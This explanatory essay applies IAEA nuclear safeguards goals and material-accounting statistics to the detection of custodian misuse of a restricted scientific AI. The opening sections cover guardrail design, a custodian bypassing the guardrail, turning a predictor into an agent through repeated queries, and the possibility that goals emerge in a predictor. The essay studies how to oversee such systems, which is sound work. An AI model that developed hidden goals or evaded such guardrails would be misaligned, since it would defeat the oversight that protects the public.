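# Nuclear safeguards goals as a model for detecting misuse of a guarded scientific AI

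## What is being guarded, and against whom?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency plans its inspections around two goals, which set how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should notice the loss. Similar questions arise for advanced AI. A system that answers scientific questions well enough to speed up medicine could also speed up work on weapons, so its holder might let only approved people question it. A system restricted this way is a guarded scientific AI, and its custodian is the company, agency or state that holds it and decides who may question it.

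Restricting access to the AI protects the public from outsiders, but not from a custodian that uses the AI's answers for weapons work. The nuclear example looks most useful for guarding against such a custodian, because the IAEA also inspects parties that hold dangerous material legally.

### An AI that answers but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the most developed proposal for a purely scientific AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Bengio and his colleagues think that agents (systems that plan and act to reach goals) could escape human control if they had superhuman abilities. They propose instead to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it.

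The design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the observed data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. Ideally it averages over every theory T, weighting each by how credible the data make it:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data), summed over all theories T

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut that weight by a factor of 1,024. Nobody can enumerate all theories, so in practice a neural network would approximate the weighted sum over them.

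Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Their system keeps the intelligence but has few affordances, because its only action is to compute a probability. Its training also gives it no preferred outcome, so it resembles a classifier that only fits probabilities to observations more than a chess program, which favours winning over losing. It carries no memory between queries, so the same question always gets the same answer. The system is still capable enough that it could propose experiments by estimating how far each would narrow the field of competing theories, and human scientists would then carry them out.

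Whether such a system would lack goals is open to dispute. A critic on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, pointed out that even an ordinary language model can be described as merely predicting the next word, and that this description does little to settle whether it has goals. The critic expects a powerful enough predictor to form hypotheses about itself, and thinks that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise from errors in its model of the world. Bengio and colleagues agree that agency might emerge in unexpected ways and call for more research. Even if they succeed completely in building a system without goals, the people who hold it will still have goals of their own.

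### What honesty leaves open

The later work on the design explicitly excludes misuse by people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Training never rewards the system for what happens after somebody uses its answers. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, a pattern that is rare among possible predictors and that training does not encourage. The proof depends on stated assumptions and covers only hidden goals within the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, also excludes deliberate misuse.

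The gap follows from the design. An honest predictor's answer depends on the question and the evidence, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons designer who type the same question receive the same probability. The predictor also has no memory, for safety reasons, so it cannot detect when fifty harmless-looking questions from one team are harmful in combination. Detecting that pattern requires records kept outside the AI.

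In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described two ways people might misuse a Scientist AI. A user could use its theories directly to cause harm, for instance with biological weapons, explosives or mass propaganda. Or someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Their technical remedy is a guardrail, in which another instance of the same AI estimates the probability that a question or an answer will lead to harm. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. In their 2026 version, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains.

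This could be a good defence against a member of the public with bad intentions, but it is much weaker against the custodian. The guardrail is part of the code that surrounds the predictor, and the custodian runs that code and sets the threshold. A custodian bent on misuse can therefore bypass the guardrail and query the predictor directly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical solutions alone cannot deal with any of these risks, and they also called for legislation, regulation and international treaties.

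### The outsider, the insider and the custodian

It helps to be specific about who might misuse a guarded AI, because the defences differ.

An outside user is someone who gets access, either with the custodian's approval or by slipping past its checks, and then seeks help with something harmful. Identity checks, refusals and the guardrail can all help stop this person, and the custodian wants them to work. A rogue insider is an employee or contractor who uses the custodian's own access against its wishes, perhaps on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. Insiders are harder to catch, but the custodian still has good reason to try. When the custodian itself is the offender, it controls all the defences that are supposed to stop it.

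The line between the custodian and other actors is not always sharp. A chief executive who orders weapons work with the company's authority is acting as the custodian, while one who does it without the board's knowledge is closer to a rogue insider. If a government takes over the decision about who may question the AI, the government becomes the custodian, even if the company still runs it in name.

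*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) similarly separates destructive chaos caused by weak actors from the concentration of power among strong actors, and treats loss of control to rogue AIs as a third category of catastrophe. Most outside users are weak actors, while a custodian is almost by definition a strong one. Stricter access rules make the custodian stronger, since fewer others can put the same questions to the AI.

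Detection goals, as opposed to better locks, also seem especially suited to guarding against the custodian, because a warning is worth having when somebody can act on it. A custodian is easy to find and put under pressure. It has offices, data centres and contracts, and either answers to a government or is one. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* makes a similar point about nuclear material. A small loss of plutonium may matter little for a state that has other routes to a bomb, but it matters a great deal if a terrorist group that wants only a few weapons has taken it. Timely warning, as it applies to states, does not carry over directly to such groups, because they are immune to political pressure and may avoid capture for a long time.

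### Restricted access in 2026

Nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues give only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that turns raw text into data the predictor can learn from. But restricted access is already common for powerful ordinary models, which can act as well as answer questions.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used the model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital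 signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both. Its competitor OpenAI took a similar approach to access in September. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

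By December the findings themselves had become sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards for both their internal and commercial models.

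Nothing here suggests that either company used a model for weapons work, and there are good reasons to keep the details of such an attack secret. Still, the episode illustrates the custodian problem. The companies' own staff asked the questions of models that no outsider could use, and the companies decided with one government what everyone else would learn. Those restrictions guard against outside users, but they also remove most of what an outsider would need to check the custodians. The government that knew the secret could also be the custodian of some future system.

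### Inspecting a lawful holder

Nuclear diplomacy faced a comparable difficulty in the 1960s. Uranium and plutonium can fuel power stations or bombs, and many states wanted the power stations. The IAEA's founding statute, in force since 1957, gave the agency the task of spreading the benefits of atomic energy while ensuring, so far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and all the rest. The rest promise to accept IAEA safeguards and not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

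Each non-nuclear-weapon state carries out its promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. The template is the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early discovery. The paragraph has no figures for "timely" or "significant", so the agency had to supply them.

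Nuclear safeguards are a candidate model for AI because the inspected party is allowed to have the material being inspected. A state visited by an IAEA inspector owns its plutonium lawfully, will still own it after the inspection, and has promised only to keep it out of weapons. The template's terms reflect this. The state keeps the accounts, and the agency verifies them with its own measurements and observations. Inspectors must avoid hampering the state's economic development and must protect its industrial secrets. The state can object to a particular inspector, although repeated refusals may bring the matter before the agency's Board of Governors. An AI company would probably ask for most of the same terms.

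The template also lowers the burden of proof. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act without proof of a bomb if it finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

"Diversion" has a similar breadth. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines it, for states with comprehensive agreements, as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". A state that cannot account for its material may therefore be treated as having diverted it, even if nobody can show where the material went. But diversion does not include every military use. A state may withdraw material from safeguards to power naval vessels if it first informs the agency and agrees arrangements with it. For AI, diversion would mean using a system's answers for weapons work, and the parties would likewise have to agree in advance which defence research is allowed.

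Two differences count against the model. First, no treaty obliges the custodian of an AI to accept inspectors, so there is not yet a promise to verify. Second, the nuclear rules are loosest for the states with the most weapons. According to the glossary, the five nuclear-weapon states need not accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they have volunteered some civilian material and facilities, partly to calm fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and an AI agreement that followed this pattern might be loosest for the countries with the strongest systems.

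*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools for their possible use on AI. But nobody appears to have adapted the agency's goals to AI by publishing a figure for how many of an AI's answers would amount to a significant quantity, or for how soon an inspector should detect their diversion.

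## How did "significant quantity" and "timely detection" become numbers?

The IAEA asked a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), to express paragraph 28 in numbers. According to the physicist Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and decided that four terms needed a number.

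Two of them come from the paragraph's wording, with "significant quantities" becoming the significant quantity (SQ) and "timely detection" becoming a detection time. The paragraph also refers to deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. Because a risk is a probability, SAGSI added a detection probability, the chance that inspection reveals a diversion of a given size if one has happened.

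The remaining term, the false alarm probability, is only implicit in the text. Nobody can measure nuclear material exactly, so a plant's records and measurements disagree slightly even when nothing has been diverted. An agency that treated every discrepancy as a diversion would accuse every operator it visited, so someone has to decide how often inspectors may raise a false alarm.

SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. It called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such. The IAEA later included them in its safeguards glossary, which was first published in 1980 and has no legal status, according to its foreword. The figures therefore help inspectors plan their work, but they do not define a breach. A state that diverted one kilogram of plutonium to a weapons programme would be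 breaking its agreement, even though that amount is far below the SQ.

Deterrence itself never received a number. The IAEA calls it "essentially non-quantifiable" and simply expects it to grow as detection improves.

### How much material matters

The IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. The harm that safeguards are meant to catch is therefore a single bomb, however small or crude.

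The amount depends on the material. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. Reactors turn uranium into plutonium and thorium into uranium-233, both of which can be used in weapons.

The agency classes these materials as direct-use if a state can make a weapon from them without enriching them further or transforming them in a reactor, and as indirect-use if they need one of those steps first. Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel still counts as direct-use because a state can extract it chemically.

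| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

For enriched uranium, the figures refer only to the mass of uranium-235. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. Fresh fuel for a common type of power reactor is enriched to about 4%, so an SQ of it contains nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

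The number of SQs in a stock of uranium triples when its enrichment reaches 20%, because the agency then counts it as direct-use material. A stock of 375 kg enriched to just under 20% holds about 75 kg of uranium-235 and amounts to one SQ. At exactly 20% the same stock amounts to three, although the uranium has hardly changed.

An SQ allows for the material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting it and manufacturing the parts. People often mistake an SQ for a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going and doesn't account for those losses.

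The SQ is the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a weapon, and that amount depends on the adversary the agency assumes. Another common mistake is to read the SQ as the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects that reading and also objects to describing the SQ as roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Critics have long argued that the IAEA's values are too high.

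### How long a diverter would need

To decide how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, the agency estimates how quickly a state could use the material it had taken. This estimate, called the conversion time, is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. It excludes the time needed to transport the material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

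| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times are longer for material that needs more work before it can be used in a weapon. Metal only has to be shaped, while a compound must first be converted to metal. Irradiated fuel is dangerously radioactive and needs chemical separation before that conversion. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, and thorium must be irradiated in a reactor.

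All these estimates assume the worst case, in which the state already has everything for the weapon except the nuclear material. Every facility it needs exists, in secret if necessary. Its engineers have practised on dummy components made from a substitute material, and have built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts. In its 2001 glossary, the agency also assumed that the state would plan its steps to keep the risk of discovery low until it had completed at least one device.

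The IAEA assumed that a state might have a secret bomb workshop standing idle, even though few states do, because its inspectors in the 1970s and 1980s could not rule one out. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that the agency knew of no signs of a wholly secret programme that inspectors could detect with the methods they had. It also thought that no government would let international inspectors roam its territory in search of one.

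The assumption also let the agency apply the same conversion times to every state, without making awkward judgements about each government's competence or intentions. This burdens states that have no workshop and would need years to build one, because inspectors visit them as though they could finish a weapon within weeks.

The shortest estimate has some historical support. Cochran compared it with the time taken to make the Hiroshima bomb, whose non-nuclear parts were also ready before the uranium was. By his estimate, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had not produced enough highly enriched uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. Shipping the metal to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, took about two days, and the last finished components left by air on the morning of 26 July. Los Alamos must therefore have made those components in nine days or less. Cochran concludes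 that 7–10 days is reasonable for a state today. This is only one case, and from a huge wartime project, but the IAEA's estimate also assumes a fully prepared state.

### From conversion times to inspection dates

The conversion times led to the agency's three timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion of one SQ. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. It reasons that, under the worst-case assumption, this should roughly match the conversion time. The goals are one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for irradiated direct-use material and one year for indirect-use material.

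Except for metal, each goal equals or slightly exceeds the longest matching conversion time. The agency sets a single goal of one month for all unirradiated direct-use material, including metal, which a state could turn into components in 7–10 days. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have the components ready about three weeks before the next one. Cochran calls this gap "puzzling", and it became one of the main complaints about the goals.

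A three-month goal means that inspectors must check at least every three months. This goal applies to light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, because they hold spent fuel. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a slide presentation critical of the agency's figures, reports that such a reactor is usually inspected four times a year. It reports only one inspection a year in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The agency allows longer timeliness goals once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

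A state can divert material quickly or slowly, so frequent visits are not enough. In an abrupt diversion, it takes one SQ or more within a short time. In a protracted diversion, it removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings by the plant's operator.

The inspection goal for each facility therefore has two components. The quantity component determines how much inspectors must examine to conclude that nobody diverted an SQ or more over the whole balance period, and that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the facility. The timeliness component determines how often they must check for an abrupt diversion during the year.

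Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant holds several hundred kilograms of plutonium powder in sealed cans. If the state removes 8 kg in one weekend, inspectors who count cans and check seals every month have a good chance of noticing at their next visit. If it instead takes 700 g a month, a little from many cans, it will have 8.4 kg after a year. No can is missing, and each month's loss may be too small to stand out. Inspectors have the best chance of catching this by comparing the year's books with a careful measurement of all the plutonium in the plant. Monthly checks alone could miss the slow diversion altogether, while the annual measurement alone could reveal the fast one nearly a year late.

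A smaller SQ would also require more frequent inspections, so that a state could not divert an SQ between them. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. That would greatly raise costs for an agency already short of money, which helps explain why changing an SQ is politically difficult.

SAGSI's other two parameters are the detection probability and the false alarm probability. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as a "high" detection probability and 20% as a "low" one. At the low level, a check would miss four out of five diversions of the size it is designed to detect. The agency usually sets the false alarm probability at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate. These probabilities determine how many items inspectors measure and how large a discrepancy they tolerate.

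For some years inspectors in different countries applied the goals differently. Jon Jennekens, who became head of the safeguards department in 1987, ordered a single set of rules, according to *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* by Larrimore, the project's technical secretary. The resulting Safeguards Criteria, which the agency introduced in 1991, specify which checks inspectors must make at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly. A facility fully meets its inspection goal if inspectors have satisfied all the relevant criteria and resolved in good time every anomaly involving one SQ or more.

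The agency could then measure how often it met its goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material, and partly met it at another 7%. It fully met the goal at 93% of the 58 evaluated facilities where some of that material was unirradiated. A missed goal means that inspectors had not done enough to conclude that all the material was there, not that any was missing.

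### What changed by 2022

The SQs and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Moore quotes, traces the two enriched-uranium values to the first edition, in 1980.

The meaning of detection time, however, has changed. In 2001 it was the maximum time inspectors could take to detect a diversion. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one SQ of weapons-usable metal. The agency's example is a state that diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without telling the agency, and turns the plutonium into metal at a secret site. Inspectors have longer to catch the diversion than the final conversion because more work remains after the diversion.

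This change fits the "state-level concept", under which the agency plans inspections around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) adds that checking the accounts of nuclear material on site remains central to the work.

The three timeliness goals are also less prominent. The 2001 glossary has an entry listing them, but the 2022 edition's chapter on safeguards concepts does not. That chapter keeps the timeliness component of the inspection goal and still uses conversion times to set requirements under the Safeguards Criteria. Specialists still use the goals. Carlson and colleagues listed all three in 2020, and in 2025 Nuclear Policy 101 still gave one month as the official goal for plutonium metal. Larrimore notes that the Safeguards Criteria remain in use, for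 instance in the few states whose older agreements cover only specified items.

The agency now sets performance targets for states with a tailored plan. One example it gives is the required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a period of time. This target combines three of SAGSI's four parameters, but the probability and the period can now differ between states.

### The recipe behind the numbers

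The method behind these goals does not depend on anything peculiar to uranium or plutonium, so one could try it on other things that a lawful holder might misuse, such as an AI's answers. It has four steps:

1. **Choose the harm.** The IAEA chose one nuclear explosive device. It could have chosen an arsenal of ten, which would have made every SQ about ten times as large and allowed a state to build several bombs before the goals were breached. This is a political choice about what the world most wants to prevent.

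2. **Work back to an amount.** The agency asked how much material could lead to that harm, allowed for losses along the way, and settled on the level at which it could no longer exclude a weapon. Physics narrows the answer without settling it, as the gap between 8 kg and 4 kg of plutonium shows.

3. **Estimate the time to harm.** The agency looked at the form of the material and the work still to be done, and assumed that everything it could not inspect was ready. The estimate covers only the time until the components exist. It reserves no time for governments to respond, so anyone who wants a warning they can act on must set a shorter goal.

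4. **Choose tolerable error rates.** Inspectors will miss some diversions and raise some false alarms. With the same measurements, they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and better measurements cost money and disrupt the plant. The right balance depends on how bad a missed diversion would be, how much the inspectors can spend, and how many unfounded inquiries honest operators will put up with.

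## How do inspectors test whether nuclear material is missing?

Once the agency has chosen its error rates, inspectors at a plant have to plan checks that achieve them. The amount of work depends mainly on whether they can count the material or have to measure it.

An item facility keeps all its nuclear material in separate objects that stay intact while on the site, such as sealed cans or fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that power a reactor). Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. At a bulk facility, workers handle the material loose, as powder, liquid or gas. Bulk facilities include enrichment plants, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract its plutonium.

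Inspectors can detect a missing can by counting, even if its contents were measured badly. A missing litre of plutonium solution is harder to detect because it lowers one reading only slightly, and the plant's readings never quite agree even when nothing is missing.

### Counting sealed objects

At an item facility, inspectors begin with the operator's list. They count the items, check identification numbers against the list, and test a random selection to see whether the contents match. Many of these tests only have to give a yes-or-no answer. For instance, spent fuel stored under water glows blue, and an inspector using a special viewer above the pool can tell a real assembly from a dummy.

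Testing every item in a large store would take too long, so the IAEA uses a formula for how many to test:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of items that together hold one SQ. Suppose a diverter has emptied d items and inspectors test n of the N at random. The probability that any one emptied item goes untested is about 1 − n/N, so the probability that all d go untested is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

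A store might hold 500 cans, each containing 0.5 kg of plutonium. To collect one SQ, or 8 kg, a diverter must empty 16 of them. Inspectors must test about 67 cans for a 90% chance of detection (β = 0.1). The agency's "medium" level of 50% requires about 21 tests, and its "low" level of 20% about 7.

Testing roughly one can in seven gives inspectors a 90% chance of detecting a diversion, because the diverter has to tamper with so many cans. Inspectors lose this advantage when each item holds more material. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, about two spent fuel assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor contain one SQ. A diverter would need to take only two, so inspectors at a pool of 500 assemblies would have to test about 342 for the same chance of detection. If the agency halved the SQ to 4 kg, a diverter would need only 8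 of the 500 cans, and inspectors would have to test about 125.

The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a can with material missing will recognise it. That is reasonable if the can is empty, which the IAEA calls a gross defect. But a diverter could also collect 8 kg by taking 16 g from every can in the store. Each can would then be short by only 3.2%, which a quick radiation check might well miss. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many cans to find empty ones, and careful weighing and chemical analysis on a few to find small shortages. The true detection probability combines the chance of picking a defective can with the chance of recognising it, so an inspection planned for 90% detection can achieve less.

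Specialists interviewed for *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of whether neutrino detectors could be useful in nuclear energy and security, thought that counting items was already sufficient at existing reactors. None saw a benefit in also measuring a reactor's power or fuel consumption almost continuously, given the cost and other practical constraints.

### Balancing the books on loose material

At a bulk facility, inspectors rely on something closer to an audit. The operator periodically measures everything in the plant and compares the total with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

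MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Shipments" here covers everything that leaves the account, including measured waste. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 243 kg. The books show that 250 kg should be left, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 7 kg.

At an item facility, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. At a bulk facility, the MUF would be exactly zero only by coincidence. It can even be negative, meaning the plant has apparently gained plutonium. The missing 7 kg might reflect an instrument error or be a film of powder inside the equipment, or somebody might have taken it.

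To judge which explanation is plausible, inspectors need to know how large the MUF would typically be if nothing were missing, which they express as a standard deviation, σ. The IAEA's table of expected uncertainties, which dates from the 1970s and draws on operating experience, gives 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. Scrap (4%) and waste (25%) have higher uncertainties because they are much harder to measure.

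The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect follows from σ and the two error rates. Assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve. If nothing is missing, the MUF exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level has a 5% false alarm probability. Now suppose that somebody has removed an amount L. The measured MUF is then scattered around L instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, L must lie another 1.645σ above that level. The smallest loss detectable at these error rates is therefore:

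L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ, or about 3.3 standard deviations

A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with 1% measurement uncertainty has a σ of 80 kg. The smallest loss inspectors can detect there with 95% probability is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities (SQs). To detect a loss of 8 kg equally well, they would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03%.

Smaller losses can still trigger the alarm by chance, but losing one SQ barely raises the odds. With σ at 80 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time if 8 kg were missing, compared with 5% if nothing were. A higher alarm threshold makes losses even harder to detect. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) puts the usual threshold at two to three standard deviations. At three, false alarms become rare, but the smallest loss detectable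 95% of the time rises to about 4.6σ, or roughly 370 kg at this plant.

### Figures from real reprocessing plants

The 8-tonne plant closely resembles Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium. In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the smallest loss detectable there, with annual balances and 1% uncertainty, would be 246 kg. He used the same formula, so he must have assumed slightly less plutonium, around 7.5 tonnes a year.

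Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, gives a much smaller figure for Rokkasho, putting the plant's overall measurement uncertainty at 80 kg, or ten SQs. This is compatible with Miller's estimate, because 80 kg is one standard deviation and a reliably detectable loss is more than three times as large. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that Johnson, who formerly headed the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal of one SQ. By the same formula, the smallest detectable loss would still be roughly 185–210 kg.

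The difficulty comes largely from scale, because measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through a plant, while an SQ is a fixed amount. A plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. At 1% uncertainty, its σ would have been 3 kg and its smallest detectable loss about 10 kg, only slightly more than one SQ.

Better instruments help less than one might expect. Random errors partly cancel over repeated measurements, but systematic errors add up. A scale that reads 1% too high does so on every batch, so the total is also 1% too high. Suppose the 8 tonnes pass through in 100 equal batches. An independent random error of 1% in each measurement makes the total uncertain by only 8 kg, whereas a 1% error shared by all the measurements makes it wrong by 80 kg.

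Some plutonium also goes unmeasured. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe how the operator at Karlsruhe filtered samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed undissolved particles of fuel. Some of these particles ended up in the liquid waste and added to the MUF. The quantities were very small, but nobody knew them exactly.

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had a larger problem of this kind. By January 2003 it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the spent fuel it had received since 1977, a gap of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal cladding of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. That left 59 kg unexplained, more than seven SQs. Kuperman and colleagues question how Japan arrived at such precise figures, given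 how hard it is to measure plutonium in cladding and waste. The original estimate of the plutonium in the spent fuel was also uncertain.

### Checking the operator's own figures

A small MUF proves little if the operator invented the numbers. Inspectors have to consider two ways of hiding a diversion. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF", the diverter leaves the shortage visible in the accounts and hopes inspectors will blame measurement error. In "diversion into D", the operator's records list the missing material as still present, so the MUF can look normal.

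The D stands for the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' own. Inspectors measure a random sample of the material, compare each result with the declared value, and scale up the differences to the whole stock. They can also subtract D from the operator's MUF to get their own estimate of what is missing, which can reveal either kind of concealment. But their measurements also have errors, so poor instruments on either side make a diversion easier to hide.

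Inspectors did not always have independent measurements. When the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, in 1969 at West Valley in New York State, its inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and wrote down the readings, according to Ehinger and Johnson. This procedure came from the electricity companies that paid West Valley to recover plutonium from their fuel. The companies sent agents to watch the important measurements, and some of these agents began taking samples to independent laboratories. The IAEA later did the same, sending samples to its own laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

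Independence is expensive, and the agency has sometimes compromised on it. At Rokkasho, the agency shares an on-site laboratory with the operator. Kuperman and colleagues criticise this arrangement because it creates an opportunity for tampering.

### More frequent balances

If a year's plutonium is too much to measure accurately, an obvious remedy is to balance the books more often. Less material passes through in a month or a week, so the error is smaller too. For the 8-tonne plant at 1% uncertainty, and leaving aside errors in measuring the stock inside the plant, the effect is large:

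| Time between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Smallest loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

With weekly balances, the plant could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity (SQ). Miller reached a similar conclusion in 1990. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, because workers have to clean out the equipment, measure what they find and resolve the anomalies.

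Operators use near-real-time accountancy, in which they estimate the material inside the running plant from instrument readings instead of emptying the equipment. Burr and colleagues report that large reprocessing plants traditionally close their balances every 10 to 30 days. The THORP plant at Sellafield in England also calculated partial balances roughly once a day. Instruments in its tanks recorded the volume of liquid every few seconds, but staff measured the plutonium concentration much less often and inferred it from the liquid's density in between. The partial balances were therefore quicker but less certain than full ones.

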